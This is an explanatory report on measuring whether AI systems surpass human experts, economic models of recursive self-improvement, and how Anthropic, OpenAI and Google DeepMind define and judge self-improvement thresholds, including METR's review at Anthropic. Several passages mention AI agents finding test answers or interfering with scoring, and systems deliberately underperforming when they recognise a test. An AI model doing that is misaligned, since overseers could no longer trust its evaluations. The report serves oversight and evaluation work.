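Leaked answers make a system look better than it is. Suppose a model can solve half the problems in a test without having seen the answers, but a fifth of the problems appeared in its training data with their solutions. If it gets all of those right and half of the rest, it scores 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%, ahead of an expert who scores 55%. Keeping the tasks private reduces this risk. An agent can also find the answers during the test or interfere with the scoring, so METR has people review suspicious runs.

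A system that recognizes a test might hold back and appear to be below human level, or it might take more care than it does in ordinary use and score higher. To check for this, a developer can compare test scores with results on logged everyday work of similar difficulty. The developer can also train a copy of the system briefly on a few solved examples. If the copy's score jumps, the system probably already had the ability.

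The shortage of expert baselines will probably be the hardest of these problems. For 50 tasks that each take a person 40 hours, with three people per task, a developer needs 6,000 hours of expert work, or about three years of one person's time. Month-long tasks would need four times as much. By the time the experts finished, the models being tested might be out of date. A time estimate from someone who has never done a task is a weak basis for declaring that a machine has passed human level at it, but developers will be tempted to use such estimates instead of measured times.

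### The verdict for each ability

Models clearly outperform skilled people at some well-specified work that a program can score, but do worse than them at most work that requires judging what is worth doing or whether a result makes sense. The human baseline differs from row to row, so the rows can't be combined into an overall judgment of whether models have passed human level.

| Ability | People compared | Position in early December 2026 |
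|---|---|---|
| Speeding up training code | A skilled researcher with four to eight hours | Far ahead |
| Self-contained software tasks | Contractors new to the code | Ahead on tasks of several hours; uncertain on week-long tasks |
| Software work in a familiar codebase | Engineers who know the code | Not established |
| Choosing the next research step | Anthropic's researchers | Probably somewhat behind in April; no newer comparison |
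| Designing useful AI evaluations | METR's researchers | Behind |
| Scoring philosophical arguments | People given the same task | Behind |
| Freelance projects | The professional who did the project | Behind on most projects |
| Epoch AI's research and design work | Epoch's employees | Behind, apart from simple charts |
| Easy questions, including images | People in general | Usually right once, but less dependable across repeats and variants |

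A finding that a system is ahead of humans is more reliable than a finding that it is behind. If the tasks are sound and the answers haven't leaked, a high score shows that the system has the ability. But a low score may only mean that the scaffold was poor, the budget was too small or the system deliberately underperformed.

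## When improvement starts to speed itself up

Runaway improvement can begin as soon as AI's skill at finding improvements grows faster than improvements get harder to find, even if no system has passed human level in general. Good assumed this condition would be met when he argued that an intelligence explosion would occur.

Of an AI system's abilities, only those that help to improve AI affect whether improvement speeds itself up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates "narrow" abilities, which help find better algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Broad abilities don't appear in the paper's condition for algorithmic progress to keep accelerating. A system could therefore set off this acceleration while still worse than people at most kinds of work.

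### Papers and copies

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, gives the example of an AI researcher that runs on a fixed set of chips and writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two copies.

Suppose each copy of an AI system writes one paper a month, and going from two copies to four takes six papers. Two copies need three months to write them. If the next doubling takes 18 papers, four copies need 4.5 months, so progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling. Now suppose going from two copies to four takes only three papers, and the number of papers needed grows by half with each later doubling. Two copies finish in 1.5 months, and every later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Even when the problems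 keep getting harder, progress speeds up if the work needed for a doubling grows less than twofold each time.

### The growth model

The general version comes from a 1995 model of economic growth by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

- A is the level of software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of fixed hardware.
- dA/dt is the rate at which A rises over time, t.
- E is research effort, such as the number of equally skilled researchers.
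- β measures how quickly problems get harder. At zero, constant effort produces constant percentage growth. The higher β is, the faster that growth declines as software improves.
- λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress.

The condition for acceleration follows in a few steps:

1. Divide both sides by A. The growth rate of software is then A^(−β) E^λ.
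2. If a fixed number of people do the research, E is constant, and the growth rate falls as A rises.
3. Suppose instead that AI does all the research on fixed hardware. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A.
4. The growth rate is now proportional to A^(λ−β).
5. If λ/β is above 1, the exponent is positive and each improvement raises the growth rate. If λ/β is below 1, each improvement lowers it. At exactly 1, software grows at a steady percentage rate.

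Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. With β = 1 and a first doubling of 12 months, the two cases diverge like this:

| | λ = 1.2 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 times as long | 1.15 times as long |
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 13.8 months |
| Fifth doubling | 6.9 months | 20.9 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 41.8 months |
| Total for ten doublings | 70 months | 242 months |

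In the first case, the waiting times keep shrinking and add up to 12/(1 − 0.87), or about 93 months with unrounded figures. Under the formula, infinitely many doublings would therefore take less than eight years.

A λ of 1.2 is unusually high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, while economists usually expect the pace to less than double. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls λ the "stepping-on-toes" parameter, because when it is below 1, people or programs working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. But the timing depends only on the difference between λ and β, so λ = 1 and β = 0.8 give the same series.

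### Why the acceleration has to end

Software cannot become infinitely efficient in month 93, because a fixed set of chips has some best possible use. As software approaches that limit, further research achieves less and less, so the ratio falls toward zero. The formula also lets research speed up without limit as researchers are added. But *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) points out that even infinitely many brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish.

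Training also causes delay, since a leading model can take months to train. Forethought replies that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to train models faster. After a 30-fold gain, for example, they could cut training time to a third and use the remaining tenfold gain for a more capable model. That would delay an explosion but not prevent it, provided the gains kept coming.

Nobody knows how far away the physical limit is. Forethought sees no reason to expect it to be just above the first systems that can automate AI research, partly because training those systems will probably take far more computation than a human brain performs before adulthood. The comparison suggests that much more efficient learning is possible, but gives little indication of how soon anyone would achieve it.

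A ratio below 1 can still be dangerous. In Forethought's version of the model, if the ratio is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves 32-fold in about ten months. According to Forethought, this is roughly comparable to the current yearly gain from software, better chips and higher spending combined, but it would start from systems that can already do all AI research.

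### Estimates of the ratio

Researchers can estimate the ratio λ/β from human research. When software and effort both grow at steady rates, the ratio equals software's growth rate divided by effort's. Forethought reports Epoch AI's estimates for several fields, which mostly measure effort by the number of researchers or a similar count. For image recognition, the central estimate is 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. The others are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimization method), 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical formulas.

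Forethought then raises the estimate by up to a factor of two for improvements made after the main training, such as better scaffolds, and by up to another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency measures miss. This gives a best guess of 1 to 4, which Forethought lowers to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains happened while researchers had more computing power every year. The final range includes both acceleration and slowdown, and most of the adjustments are based on judgment rather than measurement.

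Ho and Whitfill tried to measure research inputs at an AI company directly. After late 2022, OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the software efficiency of language models roughly tripled each year. Weighting computing at two-thirds of research effort and staff at one-third gives a ratio of efficiency growth to input growth of about 0.96.

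They do not trust that figure much either. OpenAI also benefits from research done elsewhere. For example, language models use "residual connections", an idea that owes much to work on computer vision. Effort in universities probably grew more slowly than at OpenAI, so counting it would raise the ratio. The economic model may also be misleading. Jones designed it for economies that grow by a few percent a year. In most versions, AI researchers become more numerous rather than more intelligent, but infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would probably discover very little.

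### Whether computing power is a bottleneck

The main dispute is over how much the need for experiments would limit the speedup. AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a million extra researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting. The outcome depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily AI companies can substitute between computing and research staff, based on the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, companies shift their spending toward whichever input becomes relatively cheaper. Whitfill and Wu compared the ratio of computing to staff with their relative prices and got an elasticity of 2.58. At that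 value, extra AI researchers can make up for scarce computing, and the condition for an intelligence explosion is still λ/β > 1.

Their other version assumes that only experiments close in size to the largest current models are useful. It gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers without experiments, or experiments without researchers, achieves nothing. Research effort then stops growing, and software progress could explode only if ideas became *easier* to find as software improved. In that case a fixed number of human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

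The data are too limited to show which version is right. They include only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. A constant error in the assumed fraction would matter little, but if the true fraction changed over time, the estimate based on large experiments could be badly distorted.

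An elasticity of exactly 1 falls between these two versions, and scarce computing then slows progress without stopping it. That case requires multiplying the ratio by labor's share of research effort. Ho and Whitfill put that share at about a third, which lowers their ratio from 0.96 to about 0.3 and the image recognition ratio from 1.4 to about 0.5.

Progress may also speed up greatly before a bottleneck stops the acceleration. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through an example in which the elasticity of substitution between computing and labor is about 0.83. If the two have equal weight and computing is fixed, unlimited AI labor can raise the pace at most 32-fold. At that pace, a year's progress would take about 11 days, at least until problems got harder. Skeptics take such elasticities from the wider economy, and the essay treats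 them as only weak evidence about AI research.

Forethought expects AI researchers to find ways around the shortage of computing power. They could catch bugs before running an experiment, stop it once the answer is clear, or work on scaffolds and prompts, which need little computing. They could also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing. More efficient software also reduces the computing each experiment needs, but Whitfill and Wu note that this doesn't help if experiments must be as large as the largest models. Developers would use the same efficiency gain to build a more capable leading model, so they could run no more full-scale experiments than before.

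The main question is therefore whether discoveries made at small scale work at large scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that a few innovations that help more at larger scales may account for much of the measured gain in efficiency. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) gives the transformer, the design behind modern language models, as an example. AI researchers limited to small experiments might have overlooked it. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that people may have found this kind of algorithm because they expected more computing power each year and had little reason to look for other kinds.

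Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote earlier estimates of the ratio, thinks the evidence is too weak to make an explosion on fixed computing power likely. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he puts the probability at 10% to 20% over the next three years. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's view is reasonable, given that estimates of the ratio range from well below 1 to well above it, but even 10% is high for an event that could leave developers only months to respond.

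### Amdahl's law

A process can speed up only as far as its slowest necessary part allows. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this point in 1967 about computers that divide work among several processors. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which 80 go to coding and analysis and 20 to waiting for experiments. If AI makes the coding and analysis 20 times faster, they take 4 days and the whole project takes 24, which is about 4.2 times faster. Even if the coding and analysis took no time, the project would still take 20 days, so it could not become more than 5 times faster.

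Cunningham and colleagues expect a similar effect to produce "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the software until another part limits progress. Some parts also have little room to improve. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already achieves 50% of the chip's capacity, further work can at most double the code's speed. A spurt continues if AI learns to speed up the slow part too. In the example, cutting the waiting time from 20 days to 5 would raise the maximum speedup from 5 times to 20 times.

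### While people still do part of the research

The growth model assumes that AI does all the research, which is not yet true. Cunningham and colleagues instead measure how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a 1% gain in software efficiency adds about 0.065 points. They estimate that software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so a 1% rise in effort eventually yields a 1% gain in efficiency. Progress then sustains its own acceleration if each index point raises research effort by about 15%, because a 1% gain in efficiency would raise effort by about 1% (0.065 × 15%).

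They estimate that the actual figure is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when measured gains from AI assistance were close to zero. Anthropic's staff later guessed that AI made them about four times as productive, and a 9% rise for each of those 16 points compounds to about fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the loop appears too weak for now.

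That conclusion could easily be wrong. The 9% is an average over the whole period, and recent index points have probably added more than early ones. The threshold is also uncertain, because Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate in which software improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. If effort still triples, the return to research roughly doubles and the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below 9%. But effort may have grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

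### Burtsev's threshold number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a single number for whether improvements amplify themselves:

R = χa/σ

- a is how strongly a gain in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way.
- χ is the fraction of that benefit, from 0 to 1, that survives testing, training and deployment and reaches the next system.
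- σ is how quickly further progress gets harder.

If R is above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, and if R is below 1, the effect fades. If a is 3 and σ is 2, R is 0.75 when half the benefit gets through and 1.2 when 80% does. A company could therefore cross the threshold by testing and adopting AI-written improvements more efficiently, without a more intelligent model. In the simple growth model, χa corresponds to λ and σ to β, so R is the same ratio as before, with χ now accounting explicitly for the lost benefit.

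Burtsev also accounts for the delay before an improvement helps with further research. Because of this delay, developers can pass the threshold before progress visibly quickens. Suppose software efficiency triples each year, β is 1, the delay is six months and R has just reached 1.1. By Burtsev's formula, the rate of progress rises by only about 7% a year, so software improves about 3.2-fold the following year instead of threefold. Nobody could detect that difference today, because published estimates of yearly software progress range from 1.5-fold to tenfold.

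More staff or chips can speed up progress without raising R, so a measured acceleration, such as the one METR found at Anthropic, doesn't by itself show that the threshold has been passed. The delay also limits how fast amplification can go. With R at 2 and a six-month delay, for example, the pace can at most double every six months, however many researchers there are.

In Burtsev's simulations, a brief period above the threshold has lasting effects. Without feedback, the simulated system reaches general intelligence after 24 years. In one scenario with feedback, the system reaches it in about 13 years, even though R rises only slightly above 1 and falls back well before then. Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback for illustration, so these figures are not forecasts.

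One company's data may also fail to show that the threshold has been crossed, because improvements spread between companies. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's work. Each would be below the threshold alone, but together they reach 1.1, which is above it.

### What data would settle the value

The most direct test would randomly assign research teams to a newer or an older model and compare how much each group improves the software. If the models were one index point apart, companies could compare the difference between the groups with the 15% threshold. They would have to repeat the test with each generation of models because the effect of an extra point changes.

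For the rest of the condition, Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how much computing power they used to train recent models, and how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Outsiders have little reliable data on the computing power used for training after 2024, and almost none on what companies spend on running AI for research.

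To find out whether computing power is a bottleneck, companies could randomly vary how many researchers and how much computing power each team gets. An easier option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling either one alone would add little but doubling both would add a lot, computing power is a serious bottleneck. The managers would be guessing, but they have experience making these decisions.

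Ho and Whitfill would also test how much software progress comes from better data rather than better algorithms, and whether algorithms that work in small training runs keep working in large ones. The second test needs enough computing power to train a leading model, so only a few organizations could run it.

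## How companies define and judge a self-improvement threshold

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a written policy that specifies how far AI must speed up or take over AI research before the company should take stronger precautions. Each company judges for itself whether it has reached that point. Anthropic did so publicly in 2026, and its answer changed from no in August to yes in November.

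### The three thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to cross its threshold. One is for its models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other, which Anthropic calls "dramatic acceleration", has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
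- It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or general productivity, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two years used to. In Anthropic's example, a normal year triples both computing power and the efficiency of algorithms, a ninefold gain. At double the rate, a year's gain is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. This wording comes from version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July and which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on December 2.

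The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can do AI research without people. OpenAI would accept either of two signs of that: a superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models produced in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

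The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. The company reaches the lower one when it has used a model to speed up AI development and AI progress has accelerated substantially from historical rates. A model reaches the higher one if it can fully automate the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at roughly the same total cost.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
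|---|---|---|---|
| What the company measures | Pace of overall AI progress, or ability to replace its research staff | Help to each researcher (High); a superhuman researcher or the pace of new generations (Critical) | Pace of AI progress, or ability to automate any research team |
| Reference | The rate expected without AI, and the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much | 2024 | "Historical rates", with no dates |
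| Required speed-up | 2 times | 5 times, for Critical | "Substantial" |
| Can a forecast trigger it? | Yes | Not for the speed-up | Not for the speed-up |
| What crossing requires | Published risk analysis, with outside review if redactions are heavy | Stronger security at High; safeguards during development at Critical | Stronger security for weights, and a safety review before release or large-scale internal use |

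If AI made a company's models improve 2.5 times as fast as before, the company would have crossed Anthropic's threshold but reached only half the speed-up in OpenAI's Critical level. Under Google DeepMind's wording, someone would have to judge whether that speed-up is substantial.

OpenAI's other sign of a Critical model, a superhuman research scientist, is no easier to apply. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that models already beat people at some narrow research tasks, so OpenAI should explain what else such a scientist has to do. The essay also criticizes the framework for not defining adequate safeguards for a Critical model. Outside groups tested GPT-5.5's biological and cyber abilities before its release, but the system card named no outside evaluator for self-improvement.

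Anthropic's policy defines the threshold more precisely than the response to it. It recommends that any developer past the threshold make a strong case that no one, including state-backed thieves and the company's own chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one on their own. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard alone. Its plans include ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development work, and systematic checks of its models' behavior. Crossing the threshold does not in itself require the company to pause.

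### What counts as doubling

Anthropic has rewritten the threshold twice since February 2026. The February version referred to compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic (2026) specified that it meant the pace of AI progress.

Those two readings can differ greatly. Suppose half of normal progress comes from growing computing power and half from better algorithms, and that the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of research labor. If AI doubles the researchers' productivity, algorithms improve 1.4 times as fast and overall progress is only 1.2 times as fast. To double overall progress, algorithms must improve three times as fast, which takes nine times the research labor.

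In July, Anthropic decided that AI does not cross the threshold if it only makes up for a slowdown in progress. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its old rate because good ideas had become scarce, but AI keeps it at the old rate. AI has then doubled the pace compared with a world without it, but the threshold is not crossed, because the trend might continue instead of accelerating. That is reasonable for a rule meant to catch the start of runaway improvement. However, a company in that position would depend heavily on AI for its research, and the acceleration test would not detect this. The policy's separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings would have to cover that danger.

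### The August judgement

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) applied the new wording in August. The company rated the risk from automated research as low, but ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that it was less confident than before because models had saturated the best task-based tests. The argument now relies more on the pace of progress.

In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in a private version, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up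 of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference matters because readers could take "not yet" to mean that the models were still some distance from the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they might already have crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning. Both judgements can be right, since an early warning should come before the danger.

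### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its assessment of the speed-up on the same day. Its staff had spent the period between August 12 and October 29 at Anthropic, and their combined time came to roughly 2.5 full-time jobs, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

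METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

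Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations METR offered for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would probably mean 1.9 exaggerates the speed-up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case 1.9 could be about right.

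Small differences in these ratios mean large differences in progress. The table converts them using Anthropic's example of a ninefold gain in a normal year, on the assumption that each one-point rise in the index requires multiplying computing power or efficiency by the same factor.

| Speed-up | Where the figure comes from | Gain in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Lowest alternative analysis | 11-fold |
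| 1.4 | All developers included | 22-fold |
| 1.9 | Main estimate | 65-fold |
| 2.0 | Anthropic's threshold | 81-fold |
| 2.9 | Highest alternative analysis | 585-fold |

The estimate also depends on which models are included. It rose from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card to 1.9 in METR's assessment, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, attributes part of that rise to internal models. He thinks these models rule out the view that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, which someone could still argue from released models alone. Outsiders can't repeat this check because they can't test models that Anthropic has not released.

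Lewis's objection about unequal units applies here too, so progress may not be twice as fast even if the index gains twice as many points per year. METR limits its result to well-specified tasks. The result is good evidence that scores on such tasks are rising faster, but weaker evidence about research judgement, where models have done worse.

### How METR tried to find the cause

The index could rise faster for reasons other than AI, such as more computing power. According to Lorica, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR also had staffing figures, records of how employees used AI, and the interviews. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called that judgement substantially uncertain. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

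Read strictly, METR's central estimates do not meet Anthropic's first condition, which requires the rate of progress to be double both the earlier rate and the rate Anthropic would expect without AI. The estimates come close to doubling the earlier rate but fall further short of doubling the rate without AI. If progress went from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI contributed 0.72 and other factors 0.18. The rate without AI would have been 1.18, so AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Even if the overall speed-up were exactly 2, this figure would be only about 1.7. The second condition is much looser, since it requires only that AI plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling.

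Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read the evidence differently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued in a personal capacity that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold already. The essay then works backward from a doubling of overall progress to how much AI must be helping researchers:

1. Progress comes from training compute and from better algorithms. If only the algorithms have sped up, they must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2 to 3 times after allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.
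2. Better algorithms take both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments have not sped up, labor must rise by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. That brings the figure to about 10 today.

Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from internal models, which is close to the result. This match supports the result only modestly, because each step uses a rough assumption and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. Ten times the labor here means each researcher works ten times as fast, which is worth more than hiring ten times as many people, because they would get in each other's way.

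### What readers cannot check

METR had the right to publish its conclusions, but not all of its evidence. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether it mattered. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

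The public can examine the AECI estimate, but Cotra notes that METR's main reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI were redacted. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers cannot check METR's statement that it found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. The private material included measurements from several stages of training, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts of a future model's performance.

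Mowshowitz infers, plausibly, that METR's private case is stronger than its public one, since METR found the redacted evidence more informative. But METR also acknowledged that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine that evidence, so publishing it might not settle the disagreement. Publication would still let other researchers test whether the 80% figure depends on one debatable interpretation. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena the full report, which would give legislators the evidence without revealing it to competitors.

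### Staff surveys and public measures

Asking researchers how much AI helps them is quicker than an eleven-week investigation, and Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and that the survey results provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR objected to the number of people surveyed and to the survey's coarse questions and their framing. It also thought the report overlooked the possibility of AI substantially accelerating research before automating all of it.

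People also find it hard to estimate their own speed-up, as METR knew from its earlier research. In its 2025 randomized trial, experienced programmers did some tasks with AI tools and others without. They believed the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had actually taken 19% longer. The trial shows that people can sincerely report a speed-up when the tools slowed them down, though today's tools are far better, so people may not err in the same direction now.

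Readers of the February report could not examine the survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* observes that the report relied substantially on private evidence, including the survey, internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. Because the company summarized this evidence instead of including it, the report had no specific redactions for METR to comment on but was still hard to check.

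Counting code avoids relying on self-assessment but requires an estimate of what the code is worth. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several standard economic models to Anthropic's figure of eight times as much merged code per day. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, which Anthropic doubts. Kwa also notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Even if it is right, doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily double the pace of AI progress.

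In September, Anthropic began publishing the share of its research and development that Claude leads, which was then 26%. This measure does not depend on staff opinion. Other companies could report the same figure without revealing how they train models, which makes it easier to publish than most of what METR saw. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Those dates are very uncertain because the trend is short and Claude does the grading.

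The measure also tracks who does the work, while the threshold concerns how fast models improve. AI could lead most of a company's research without speeding it up much, if people still had to wait as long for experiments. Outsiders need figures on both, and on the computing power used for training, to tell whether automation is making models improve faster.

### The November determination

Anthropic, which was then preparing to sell shares to the public, told investors in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, it published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, where it judged that the model had not met the threshold but called the assessment uncertain. The next day, it announced in a second amendment that the company had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that these statements are compatible because the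 system card concerns a single model, while the second amendment concerns the future of the company's research.

Anthropic based the determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The determination therefore depended on the words "or expect" in the policy. The AECI data gave an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so they could not establish whether progress had doubled. If the policy had required an observed doubling, Anthropic would probably have had to wait for several more models, and the speed-up could have grown in the meantime.

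Letting a forecast trigger the rule is sensible when the danger may come quickly, but it gives the company more discretion, because two honest teams could look at the same index and expect different things from the next model. The forecasts that would show whether Anthropic's expectation was reasonable are among the figures it shared with METR but has not published. Outsiders therefore have little to check its conclusion against, and would have had no more if it had reached the opposite one.

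The reference period could also have changed the result. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but Anthropic's rule calls for a baseline without significant help from AI, and Claude was already writing some of the company's code by the end of that period. If this help had raised the average pace by a ninth, the baseline without AI would be 0.9 instead of 1, and the figure of 1.9 would rise to 2.1. Including all developers gives a figure of 1.4, which is too low for a small correction to the baseline to matter.

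Anthropic's policy requires outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as a model that crosses the threshold. But the threshold concerns the pace of progress, which describes a company's research as a whole rather than any one model. Read literally, the policy would let Anthropic announce that it has met the threshold and still have no model that triggers the required review. This gap may not matter yet, because METR has been reviewing Anthropic's reports anyway, but a better rule would tie this requirement to Anthropic's determination that it has met the threshold.

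### Google DeepMind's opposite finding

Google DeepMind looked for the same effect in October 2026 and reported no significant speed-up. As evidence, Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reports that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, though AI wrote most of the company's production code, and that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

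This does not contradict METR's finding, because the two companies may really differ. The indexes also differ, and the 88% can't be compared with Anthropic's 26%, since the first counts code changes that involve people and the second counts research tasks that Claude leads. The two assessments agree that a company can hand most of its coding to AI before anyone can show a faster pace of progress. Anthropic's staff were already relying heavily on Claude for code when METR's reference period ended.

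The explanation for Argon shows how much the judgment depends on what a gain is attributed to. A score above the trend could be the first sign of acceleration, and AI could have helped the company make better use of its extra computing power. Google DeepMind judged the cause itself, as Anthropic did in August. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International. Kavukcuoglu may have meant any use of AI to build its successors, which would be consistent with a steady index. If the remark meant that AI had sped up progress, it would be hard to reconcile with the October report. Google DeepMind's threshold has no figure that would settle which meaning counts.

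## Writing a rule for when to stop

When Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its acceleration threshold, its policy called for stronger precautions, not a halt. A rule that does require a halt needs a trigger, an activity to stop, a condition for resuming, and a judge. In late 2026, senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic began to argue publicly about such a rule, mostly about its trigger.

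### Possible triggers

A trigger should go off before the danger arrives, and a company should not be able to avoid it while still making its systems more capable. None of the obvious candidates meets both requirements well.

| Trigger | When a developer knows the value | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used for training | Before the run | Better algorithms need less of it |
| Pretraining loss | Roughly before the run, exactly afterward | Leaves out later training |
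| Capability index | After training | Tests saturate, and a model may underperform |
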